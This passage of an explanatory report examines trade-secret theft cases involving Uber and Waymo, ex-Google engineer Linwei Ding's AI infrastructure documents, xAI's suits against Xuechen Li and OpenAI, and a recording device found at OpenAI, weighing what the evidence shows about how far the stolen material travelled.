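The court directed the injunction at Uber because Levandowski was not a defendant. The most Uber could do to make him return the files was threaten to fire him, and it eventually did fire him after he repeatedly refused to testify. The injunction therefore kept Levandowski away from Uber's lidar work but did not get the files back.

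### What the settlement added

The trial opened on 5 February 2018, and the companies settled before the fifth day of proceedings. Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its equity, worth about $245 million at the valuation they used. Uber also promised not to put Waymo's confidential information into its own hardware or software, according to *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit* (Korosec, 2018). The promise covered software even though the trial had concerned only hardware secrets. AMSC's settlement, by contrast, had licensed Sinovel to keep using stolen code.

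Khosrowshahi said at the time that he did not believe any trade secrets had reached Uber or that Uber had used Waymo's proprietary information. Uber may have paid because it expected to lose, or because it wanted to end an embarrassing trial that was holding up its business, so the size of the payment does not show that he was wrong.

The companies jointly hired an independent software expert to check that Uber kept its promise, according to a filing quoted by 9to5Google (2019). Uber disclosed in April 2019 that the expert's interim findings were mixed, and in November that the final findings were "adverse" on certain functions of its self-driving software. Uber said it would probably have to buy a licence from Waymo or redesign the software. Waymo said the findings further confirmed that Uber had misappropriated its software.

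This is the best public evidence that Uber was using some of Waymo's technology, because it comes from a reviewer whom both sides had hired and Uber disclosed it. It does not show how Uber got the technology. Waymo had separately alleged in 2017 that Uber was misusing two secrets in its planner software, which processes sensor data and controls the car's movement, according to NDTV. The files that prosecutors later charged Levandowski with taking mostly described lidar hardware. By his own account he also had Google source code, so a connection between what he took and Uber's software is possible, but nobody has publicly shown one. It is unclear whether Uber bought a licence or rewrote the software before it sold its self-driving group.

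### The one document in the guilty plea

Alsup had referred the case to federal prosecutors on the day he issued the injunction. In August 2019 a grand jury charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, one for each of 33 files. Twenty-six of the files came from SVN and seven from Google Drive. None of the charges depended on Uber having received or used the files.

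In March 2020 Levandowski agreed to plead guilty to the last count, and prosecutors agreed to drop the other 32. That count covered "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015", a 61-page spreadsheet from Google Drive. It listed the quarterly goals of Google's car project, which was called Chauffeur, and the technical problems its engineers had met and solved. He admitted that the document was a trade secret, that he had downloaded it intending to benefit himself and Uber, and that he had opened it after resigning. *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, adds that he acknowledged downloading the SVN files and moving them to his own laptop. Because of the plea, prosecutors did not have to prove that any of those files was a trade secret.

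He also agreed that a reasonable estimate of the loss from his theft was up to $1.5 million, a figure that helped set the range for his sentence. It is not a market price for the spreadsheet, and it cannot be compared directly with the $245 million settlement, which covered Waymo's whole dispute with Uber.

Prosecutors argued that Levandowski had used at least some of what he took. Their evidence was that he last opened the spreadsheet on 24 February 2016, four weeks after leaving Google, though this does not show what he did with it. They thought he might have consulted it in January, while negotiating lidar milestones with Uber, or in February, when Otto was getting started. He downloaded the spreadsheet on 11 January, in the middle of those negotiations, which gives their view some support.

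If Levandowski did use the list of problems that another team had already solved, he might have left no trace. Such a list can help engineers avoid repeating that team's mistakes, but nobody could detect this by inspecting the finished lidar. The inspection of Uber's Fuji lidar was much better suited to catching a copied circuit board.

Prosecutors asked for 27 months in prison. On 4 August 2020 Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months and a $95,000 fine, calling the theft the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Alsup also ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499.22 in restitution for the cost of helping the government's investigation, and postponed the prison term because of the pandemic. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, according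 to 9to5Google's *Ex-Uber self-driving head convicted of stealing Google trade secrets pardoned by Trump*. The pardon spared him the punishment but did not undo his admissions about the files.

Google also won a much larger sum from Levandowski in private arbitration, and a California court turned that award into a judgment of about $179 million in March 2020. The judgment is poor evidence about the files, because Alsup said the arbitration was about the poaching of Google's staff. Levandowski filed for bankruptcy the day the court entered the judgment and argued that Uber had to pay it under an agreement they had signed when Uber bought Otto. He, Uber and Google settled that dispute in 2022.

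### How far the files got

Levandowski's admissions and Google's logs establish that he took the files. There is no public proof that he gave any of them to Uber, but the two matching lidar features suggest that some of the information in them reached the company. Alsup's preliminary findings point to possible use of that information in Uber's lidar, and the independent expert's findings point to possible use in its software, but neither shows that anyone at Uber worked from the stolen files.

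Nobody is known to have published the files. Alsup thought their contents could become public by accident, because self-driving car companies give regulators technical descriptions of their vehicles and Uber could have disclosed a Waymo secret in a routine filing. Otto's Nevada document had already revealed the number of lasers in its lidar. Court papers posed a similar risk, and the key measurements in the judge's order are blacked out. The *Settlement Agreement* (2022) between Levandowski, Uber and Google kept the courts' confidentiality orders in force. Those orders limit what the parties may disclose from the litigation, but they don't show what happened to copies that Waymo never recovered.

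## What did Linwei Ding do with Google's AI infrastructure documents?

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,200 internal documents about the company's AI data centres to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. During the same period he joined one Chinese start-up, began founding another, and told investors he could replicate Google's system. A jury convicted him in January 2026. But prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the documents to anyone, and the trial judge found that he never built a product with them.

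The evidence of what Ding did with the documents is in computer logs, chat messages and pitches to investors. His company never got far enough to leave evidence like the stolen code in Sinovel's working turbines or the Uber lidar that Waymo could inspect.

### What the documents covered

A large AI model is too big to fit on one chip. Engineers therefore split the training across thousands of connected chips running at the same time, which can shorten it from years to weeks. Google does this with tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys. Ding worked on software that helped the GPUs run efficiently.

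The Justice Department's indictment sorts the alleged trade secrets into seven categories, which fall into three groups:

- Three categories concern TPUs. They include specifications for the chip's main components, the design of the machines that hold the chips, and the design of the software that assigns groups of chips to different jobs.
- Two concern GPUs: the machines and systems that Google built around the chips, and the software that lets the chips communicate.
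- Two concern Google's SmartNIC, a network card that takes over networking work from a server's main processor and moves data quickly between machines.

Ding took descriptions of the equipment Google uses to train and run models such as Gemini. They included no model weights, so someone who had every page would still have no model to run. The software categories consist of design documents, not source code, so a recipient would also have had to write the programs.

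### How many documents he took

Published figures for the theft range from 105 to 14,000 because they count different things. The government said Ding transferred 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, Courthouse News reported. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports 14,000 files, but that figure is almost certainly the page count.

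Prosecutors charged only 105 of the documents as trade secrets. These ran to 2,425 pages, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. They made up about 8% of the documents and 17% of the pages. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to "more than two thousand pages", which fits this smaller set.

Prosecutors brought two counts for each of the seven categories of trade secrets, one for theft and one for economic espionage, so the 14 counts do not represent 14 separate thefts.

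Ding's lawyers argued that even the 105 documents were not trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and Google had already disclosed some of the information in patents. One item that Google had marked confidential was a picture of a cartoon. The jury convicted Ding on every count, so it must have found at least one trade secret in each category. No court has ruled on the other 1,150 documents.

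### How the material left Google

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into a notes program on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. A member of Google's security team testified that the pasted copies lacked details, such as a document's author and original folder, that the company's monitoring software relied on. The software also had to sift through the six million uploads and downloads it recorded each day.

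Ding's lawyers said these were personal notes to help him remember his work. He had taken notes in the same program since he joined Google in 2019, including a summary of a self-help book. This better explains why he made the notes than why he moved them out of the company.

Ding uploaded the files in two main batches. He began with 129 files on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded nearly 600 by the end of July, including 55 of the alleged trade secrets. The second batch followed in early 2023. The charges cover the period up to 17 April 2023, though according to the indictment he made his last upload on 2 May.

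### Rongshu and the first pitches to investors

Ding had been looking for a job in China since at least 2021. A recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little success. One company's technical staff worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because Google built most of its infrastructure itself. For the same reason, his documents could have been less valuable to another company.

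In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data-security start-up that wanted a chief technology officer. They spoke in May, the month the uploads began. In June Yuan offered him the job at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, and Ding accepted without telling Google.

That August Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal website and whether any of it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. The exchange hurts him because it shows that he knew the documents were off limits. It also gives his defence some support, because he distinguished the documents from what he remembered and appears to have offered Yuan only what he remembered. But he still worked for Google when he wrote the reply.

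Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and he and Yuan began planning a business around large language models. They wanted to buy many Nvidia GPUs and connect them into a supercomputer. Google's documents on GPU systems would have been more directly useful for this than its TPU designs.

They hired a consultancy, prepared a pitch asking for $5–8 million, and in April 2023 met IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures. None invested. Sinovation said the pitch left out many technical points and needed to explain the implementation in more depth.

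Prosecutors told the jury that when investors asked for more technical detail, Ding uploaded more Google documents. The dates give this some support, since Yuan told potential investors at a meeting on 17 April, the last day of the charged period, that Ding was Rongshu's chief technology officer. But the timing does not show that Ding used anything from the documents in his answers. Sinovation's complaint that the pitch it saw lacked implementation details suggests that he did not use them there, because an engineer drawing freely on thousands of pages of Google's designs should have had plenty of such details.

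### Zhisuan, the video and the Demo Day

Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April 2023. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, on behalf of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He did not incorporate the company until October, when he also hired two full-time employees and one part-time. Zhisuan proposed to make a cluster management system, the software that decides which chips in a data centre work on which job. The indictment calls Google's version the "brain" of its supercomputing data centres.

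MiraclePlus asked applicants for a product demonstration. On 19 August Ding uploaded a video from his work computer to his personal account and made it viewable to anyone with the link. An executive at MiraclePlus opened it three days later. Prosecutors said that Ding had recorded himself explaining technology built by Google, not a product developed by Zhisuan.

Ding also seems to have faked a reference. He gave MiraclePlus the name of a Google vice president who had never met him, along with an email address that prosecutors said Ding had created. The day after whoever was using that address agreed to a phone call, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place.

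MiraclePlus accepted him, and on 20 November he signed over 7% of Zhisuan in return for investment. MiraclePlus normally paid $300,000 for a stake of that size. Four days later, at the incubator's Demo Day in Beijing, he presented himself as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform from tens of thousands of chips. A slide said that his team had developed Google's platform and would replicate and upgrade it for conditions in China. On 29 November he sent colleagues a document with the same message: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

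He also listed customers. A few, including a university in Sichuan, were supposedly signing contracts, while the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a China Mobile research institute were only prospects. Nobody has publicly shown that Zhisuan delivered a working system to any of them.

### The tip that exposed him

Google nearly caught Ding three weeks earlier than it did. On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, he uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the company suspected he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the non-public Google information he held. The investigator closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads.

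The call took place at 1am Ding's time. Google had a system for spotting employees whose badge and laptop were in different places, and it should have caught him, because his former intern was swiping Ding's badge at the office in California. Google noticed the mismatch only at the end of the month, when it reviewed security footage.

Later in December Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets from the cloud to his own computer. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He resigned on 26 December.

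Around 29 December, someone outside Google told the company about Ding's Demo Day presentation. Nobody has publicly identified the person. The tip could have come from almost anyone in the industry, because Ding had spoken at a large event and MiraclePlus had published a summary of his business the next day. Google cut off his access within about an hour of the tip and found the uploads when it searched his past activity. The next morning he came to the office, failed to log in, and deleted thousands of PDFs from his work laptop.

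The FBI searched Ding's house on 6 January, the day before his flight. When agents searched his personal account a week later, it still held more than 1,000 files of confidential Google material. Ding had kept the documents private, but to raise money he had to claim publicly that he could rebuild Google's system.

### Whether he used the documents

The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the alleged trade secrets to anyone, or that he had opened the notes after uploading them. Investigators had his laptop's activity logs, his devices, both personal accounts and years of messages with his Chinese colleagues, so they would probably have found some trace if he had regularly emailed Google's designs to Rongshu or Zhisuan.

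It does not rule out every kind of use. Ding could have read a document carefully before he uploaded it, and until late December 2023 he could still open most of the originals at work. He also knew parts of the system from helping to build it. If he used a Google design to answer an investor's question, there might be no evidence of whether it came from the stolen copy, the original or his memory. Prosecutors had a similar difficulty with the spreadsheet of solved problems that Levandowski took.

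Ding's promise to replicate Google's platform is good evidence of what he hoped to do but weaker evidence of what he did, because he was trying to raise money and had already lied to MiraclePlus about his reference. The promise does show that he benefited commercially from his access to Google's technology, since that experience was most of what he could offer investors, but he could have made the same promise without taking any documents.

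The demonstration video is the closest thing to a transfer in the case. If prosecutors described it correctly, Ding showed a recipient Google's technology and passed it off as his own. But he uploaded the video four months after the period covered by the charges, so it is not one of the 105 documents. It is also unclear whether the video revealed a secret, because Google rents its AI computing systems to customers, and a video can show what such a system does without showing how to build one.

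The December download suggests that he planned to use the documents later. He made it days after telling Google that he had deleted everything, and shortly before he was due to move to Beijing. If the files were only a record of his past work, he had little apparent reason to want them on his own computer at that point. The FBI's search may have come before he used them.

The two sides also disagreed about what anyone could have done with the documents. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, reviewed all 105 and found it "very implausible" that someone could use them to replicate Google's system or even parts of it. Ding's lawyer compared them to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the value lay in the billions Google had spent on its infrastructure. Prosecutors answered that their own experts believed the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a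 system that had taken Google more than ten years.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. A design document can save an engineer months of failed attempts and still be useless to a company that lacks the chips, money and staff to build anything. Zhisuan had three employees besides Ding. The documents might have been worth much more to a large Chinese technology company with its own data centres, but there is no evidence that he offered them to one.

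Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard the whole trial, found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. Ding's lawyers relied on this finding when they argued for a light sentence, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The finding is the best available evidence on whether Ding used the documents, but it concerns building a product and does not rule out that he consulted them while preparing a pitch.

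### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and less than three hours of deliberation. The Department of Justice called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI.

On 29 June Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" when he uploaded the documents, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The seven espionage counts depended on whether Ding meant or knew that a foreign government would benefit, and on 20 August Chhabria acquitted him of all of them.

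Timing was the main problem for the government. The charged uploads ended in April 2023, but its evidence about the Chinese state came mostly from that autumn. By then Ding was citing national AI policies in presentations, courting state-owned companies, and applying to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. In that application he said he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

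Prosecutors replied that a jury could find that Ding was planning to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. They also argued that the download in December 2023, when he was openly seeking state partners, was part of the same continuing crime. The second argument might have closed the gap in time, but Chhabria said prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft.

Even the later evidence seemed thin to the judge. He wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. At most, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). A company can sell computing services to a state-owned customer without handing over the designs behind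 them, as Google Cloud does with its own customers.

Ding's incompetence also seems to have helped him. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) cite the case as an example of how a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he intended to benefit a foreign government.

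### The sentence and the appeals

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he had intended to cause one. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Levandowski had received 18 months after pleading guilty to stealing a single document.

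Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported that Ding was fined $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reported $25,000. One figure probably has an extra or missing zero, and only the written judgment can confirm which is correct. Both amounts are far below the maximum fine.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. The government will have to persuade the appeals court that a rational jury could have found the intent that Chhabria thought was missing. If it succeeds, the espionage convictions could be reinstated, but that would not show that any document reached the Chinese government, because the crime does not require it.

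### The sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which targets foreign people and organisations involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) identifies the four as an investment management company, two venture capital funds and an enterprise management centre.

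OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the US Treasury's sanctions office, freezes the MiraclePlus funds' property under American jurisdiction and bans transactions with them, except for importing goods. It also bars Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. These sanctions could hurt MiraclePlus, an incubator that backs many start-ups, far more than losing its stake in Zhisuan.

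The sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus are poor evidence that either organisation worked from Google's documents. The State Department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft of trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023. That wording could cover a company that raised money because of a theft without ever using what its founder took, and the date excludes the first batch of uploads, from 2022. The department said it sanctioned MiraclePlus for giving Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

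The next day, China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition", called on the United States to correct its mistake and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said that China's progress in AI came from its own research and investment and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. The evidence from Ding's trial indicates that his documents contributed nothing to that progress, but one failed start-up cannot show whether other stolen trade secrets did.

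### How far the documents got

Ding almost certainly took the documents. Google's logs recorded the uploads, the FBI found the files in his account, and both the jury and the judge accepted that he stole trade secrets, although his appeal is still open.

There is no public evidence that Ding transferred the documents, although his jobs at Rongshu and Zhisuan gave him ample opportunity to share them. MiraclePlus received a video that may have shown Google's technology, but it is not known to have received anything else.

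According to the record, Ding used his connection to Google to raise money and may have drawn on the documents when he wrote his pitches, but he did not turn them into a product. That may have had little to do with restraint, since his company was tiny, he was still employed in California, and the FBI took his devices the day before he was due to leave.

No one is known to have published the documents. Ding's slides and the incubator's summary of his talk were public, but their known contents are claims about what he could build, without the details needed to build it. He also had a commercial reason to keep the designs to himself, since he was asking investors to fund work that he said fewer than ten people in the world could do.

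## What happened in other cases at AI companies?

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused its former engineer Xuechen Li of copying its source code shortly before he was due to join OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI as well. A judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, and dismissed it permanently in June, because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI asked for the code, received it or used it. In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden in a conference room.

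As far as is publicly known, no trial has tested the evidence in any of these cases, unlike in Ding's. Much of the available evidence is therefore one side's account.

### What xAI accuses Li of copying

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok, the company's AI model, and had access to components across all of its technology, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025). In the summer of 2025 he sold about $7 million of his shares in two sales that xAI arranged. xAI alleges that on 25 July, the day the money from the second sale arrived, he renamed and compressed confidential files and copied them from his work laptop to personal storage. It says he also deleted his browser history and system logs.

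He resigned on 28 July. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents. xAI found the uploads on 11 August, 17 days after the copying, during a routine review of logs from its security software. Google took about 19 months to find Ding's first uploads.

The complaint describes the files' contents vaguely, as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's, and claims they could save a competitor billions of dollars in research. By the first hearing, on 2 September, Li was accused of taking xAI's "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

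xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets, but the public accusation against Li is about source code. The difference matters a lot to a recipient, because someone with only the code would still need data and chips to train a model. OpenAI already had both, so the code could have been worth far more to it than to a start-up like Ding's.

### What Li admitted, by xAI's account

Li met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August, with his criminal defence lawyer present. xAI says he admitted, in conversation and in a handwritten statement, that he took the files and tried to hide it. He has since denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

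If the handwritten statement is as xAI describes it, it is strong evidence that Li took the files. The admissions xAI describes concern only copying and concealment, so they are not evidence that he passed the files on. Li could also admit to copying files but argue that they contained no trade secrets.

The best place to look for a transfer was the personal account that held the uploads. On 18 August Li agreed to let investigators copy his devices and accounts. xAI then discovered that he had changed the password to the account with the uploads on 11 August, the day it sent him a demand letter, and had not supplied the new one. Li's lawyer said Li did not remember it. xAI also found other accounts that he had not disclosed, some holding its material. This looks bad for Li, but it doesn't show whether he was hiding a transfer or only the files.

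On 27 August, the day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li's home, his car and a hotel room, and seized phones, computers and a flash drive. The law firm Beck Reed Riden describes the searches in a series of posts that includes *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Li learned that he was the subject of a criminal investigation, which is not a charge but gave him a strong reason to say nothing in the civil suit, because prosecutors could use his answers. Judge Rita Lin ordered him to sit for questioning but let him invoke his right against self-incrimination question by question.

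Lin had already issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from using or sharing xAI's confidential information. It also barred him from any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. The order applied to the engineer himself, unlike the injunction in Waymo's case, which applied to Uber.

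The order was temporary and came early in the case, so it is not a final finding that Li stole trade secrets. Li's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue such an order. xAI's suit against Li was still active in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

### Why the judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It pointed to eight employees who had left xAI at around the same time, most of them for OpenAI, and claimed that OpenAI had organised the departures to get its secrets.

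Li was the best-known of the eight, but he never worked at OpenAI, which revoked his job offer after the restraining order. Another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, did work there, and xAI alleged that he had copied source code to a personal device before leaving xAI. But OpenAI (2025) pointed out in its answer to the suit that, by xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the code while he still worked for xAI. If so, he could have brought to OpenAI only what he remembered, unless he had made another copy.

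The evidence against the other six was weaker. Two admitted keeping xAI work chats on their personal devices and later sharing the information with an unidentified third party, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). One tried unsuccessfully to open an internal xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not accuse two others of taking anything.

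Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case this early assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim, so Lin accepted for this purpose that Li and Fraiture had copied source code. She wrote that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026).

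xAI could have connected OpenAI to the copying in several ways, and Lin found that it had not managed any of them:

- It could have shown that OpenAI encouraged the copying. Li and Fraiture had both talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, at around the time they copied the files. Lin thought this was not enough to infer that the recruiter had asked for them.
- It could have shown that the engineers used the code at OpenAI. xAI alleged no facts to support this, and Lin wrote that merely possessing trade secrets is not misappropriation.
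- It could have held OpenAI responsible as their employer. But neither man worked there when he copied the files.

The dispute over one link shows how little the recruiting messages prove. xAI alleged that on 24 July, the day before Li's upload, the recruiter sent him a link to what xAI believed was a cloud storage location. OpenAI reproduced the recruiter's emails in its court filing and said the link led to a portal with documents about pay and benefits, where Li had no permission to upload anything. If that is right, Li could not have used the link to transfer the code.

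OpenAI also said that it did not ask Li for the code or receive it, and that he never told the company he had it. OpenAI requires new employees to promise not to bring confidential information from previous employers, but this is only modest protection, since Li had signed a similar promise at xAI.

xAI's lawyers argued that they could not get evidence of encouragement until OpenAI had to hand over its internal records. This is a real difficulty for any company in xAI's position, because a rival's private messages are where such evidence would be. Lin was unmoved. In March she also refused to pause the case for six months while xAI investigated, saying it should have done so before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

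The dismissal therefore shows that xAI had too little evidence against OpenAI, not that a court examined OpenAI's systems and found no stolen material in them. xAI did have access to Li's email, and in September 2025 Lin had allowed it to start seeking evidence from third parties in its suit against Li, but it still could not point to a message asking for code or to a file that had reached OpenAI.

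According to one of Beck Reed Riden's posts, xAI made a more damaging allegation in a version of the complaint filed in October 2025, that Li used OpenAI's network during his induction to open the accounts holding the code. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that he never started the job. It also conflicts with a later post from the firm, which notes that xAI did not allege that OpenAI received any of the secrets.

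The restraining order against Li made xAI's second suit harder to win because it kept him out of OpenAI, so xAI could not argue that he had used its code there. But the order also reduced the risk that anyone at OpenAI would use the code, which matters more than the suit to an owner who mainly wants to keep a secret.

### Why a job interview does not prove a transfer

xAI filed a new complaint in March 2026 that focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. By xAI's account, OpenAI knew that its coming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning, and it was behind in training techniques that Li understood.

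This motive is plausible, but it would apply to almost any hire from a competitor, because companies recruit engineers who are good at things they want to do better. Lin found that OpenAI had asked routine questions about Li's past projects and where he would best fit. She reasoned that if such questions counted as encouraging theft, any employer that asked about a candidate's previous work could be sued. She dismissed the case permanently on 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

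An interview gives a candidate the opportunity to reveal a secret, but xAI would need evidence of what he said to show that he revealed one. Suppose an engineer tells interviewers that she improved a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. She has described her experience and probably told them nothing new. If she then shows a slide with the exact mix of training problems and the settings that worked after months of failed runs, she may well have passed on a trade secret without sending a file.

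Lin found that xAI had not shown that the OpenAI engineers who interviewed Li knew he might have disclosed anything confidential. Even if Li did reveal a secret in his presentation, OpenAI could have heard it innocently, which is not misappropriation. The ruling settles OpenAI's liability but does not establish exactly what Li said.

In some other states, xAI might have argued that an engineer in such a similar job would inevitably use what he knew. California rejects this theory because it would in effect stop people from moving to competitors. The owner of a trade secret there must show that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used it. This protects engineers who leave with only their skills, but it also means that a California lawsuit will rarely reveal that a secret was passed on by word of mouth.

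### Why use is hard to see in an AI model

If OpenAI had used xAI's code, outsiders would have struggled to find out. FBI agents could copy the software from Sinovel's turbines because Sinovel had sold the turbines. An AI company, by contrast, can keep its training code on its own servers and let customers see only its model's answers. The code affects those answers, but customers cannot see the code by reading them.

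Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, argues that AI makes it especially hard to prove that a trade secret was used, because even the people who build large models do not fully understand how they work.

Even if no one can fully explain how a model works, the programs that train it are ordinary text, so an expert with access could compare them for copied source code as in any other software case. That gap in understanding is a bigger problem when the stolen material is an idea, such as a way of choosing training data, which an engineer can apply without copying any code.

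Courts sometimes infer that a company used stolen code from evidence visible outside the company. WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued over source code that it said former senior staff had taken to a new competitor called AllRide. WeRide could not yet compare the two companies' code, but its expert witness pointed out that AllRide had publicly demonstrated advanced driving just ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide, and said that independent development in that time would have been impossible. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position.

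In 2019 a federal court in California found this evidence enough for a preliminary injunction. The radar's position makes the inference much stronger. A talented team might have worked that fast, but it would have had less reason to put the radar in the same unusual place. But the finding was preliminary and relied on WeRide's own expert, like Judge Alsup's finding about Uber's lidar.

The same reasoning would be harder to apply to OpenAI. AllRide was a new company with no earlier product, so a sudden leap in ability needed explaining. OpenAI had been building language models for years and regularly released better ones. If its next model had reasoned as well as Grok 4, that would have been weak evidence of theft.

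### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

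Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Security cameras showed him near the room on several dates before the discovery. He had no authority to attend meetings there, so he did not have legitimate access to the conversations. Investigators allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag on 5 October. Authorities arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

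The charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, rather than theft of trade secrets. It carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors therefore do not have to show that anything said in the room was a trade secret, or even that the device recorded anything. Meetings there often covered unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments, so a recording could have captured trade secrets, but no public allegation describes what, if anything, the device recorded.

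The case also has no alleged recipient. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reported that prosecutors had not accused any foreign government of directing Alfozan, and that the released material alleged no motive. Officials' statements could still suggest foreign involvement. The director of national intelligence responded to the arrest by promising to protect American intellectual property from "foreign threats", and the FBI treats protecting such technology as a counterintelligence priority.

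Alfozan and two family members had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for three days after his arrest. Prosecutors cited the tickets as a reason to keep the case sealed until he was arrested. The tickets are reasonable evidence that he might have left the country, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone was waiting for a recording. A court later ordered him to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. No plea had been reported by mid-October, and he is presumed innocent.

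OpenAI said that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. That is easy to believe because an audio recorder is poorly suited to stealing any of them, but OpenAI's statement doesn't settle what the device recorded.

### The AI cases compared

Ding's is the only criminal conviction among these cases.

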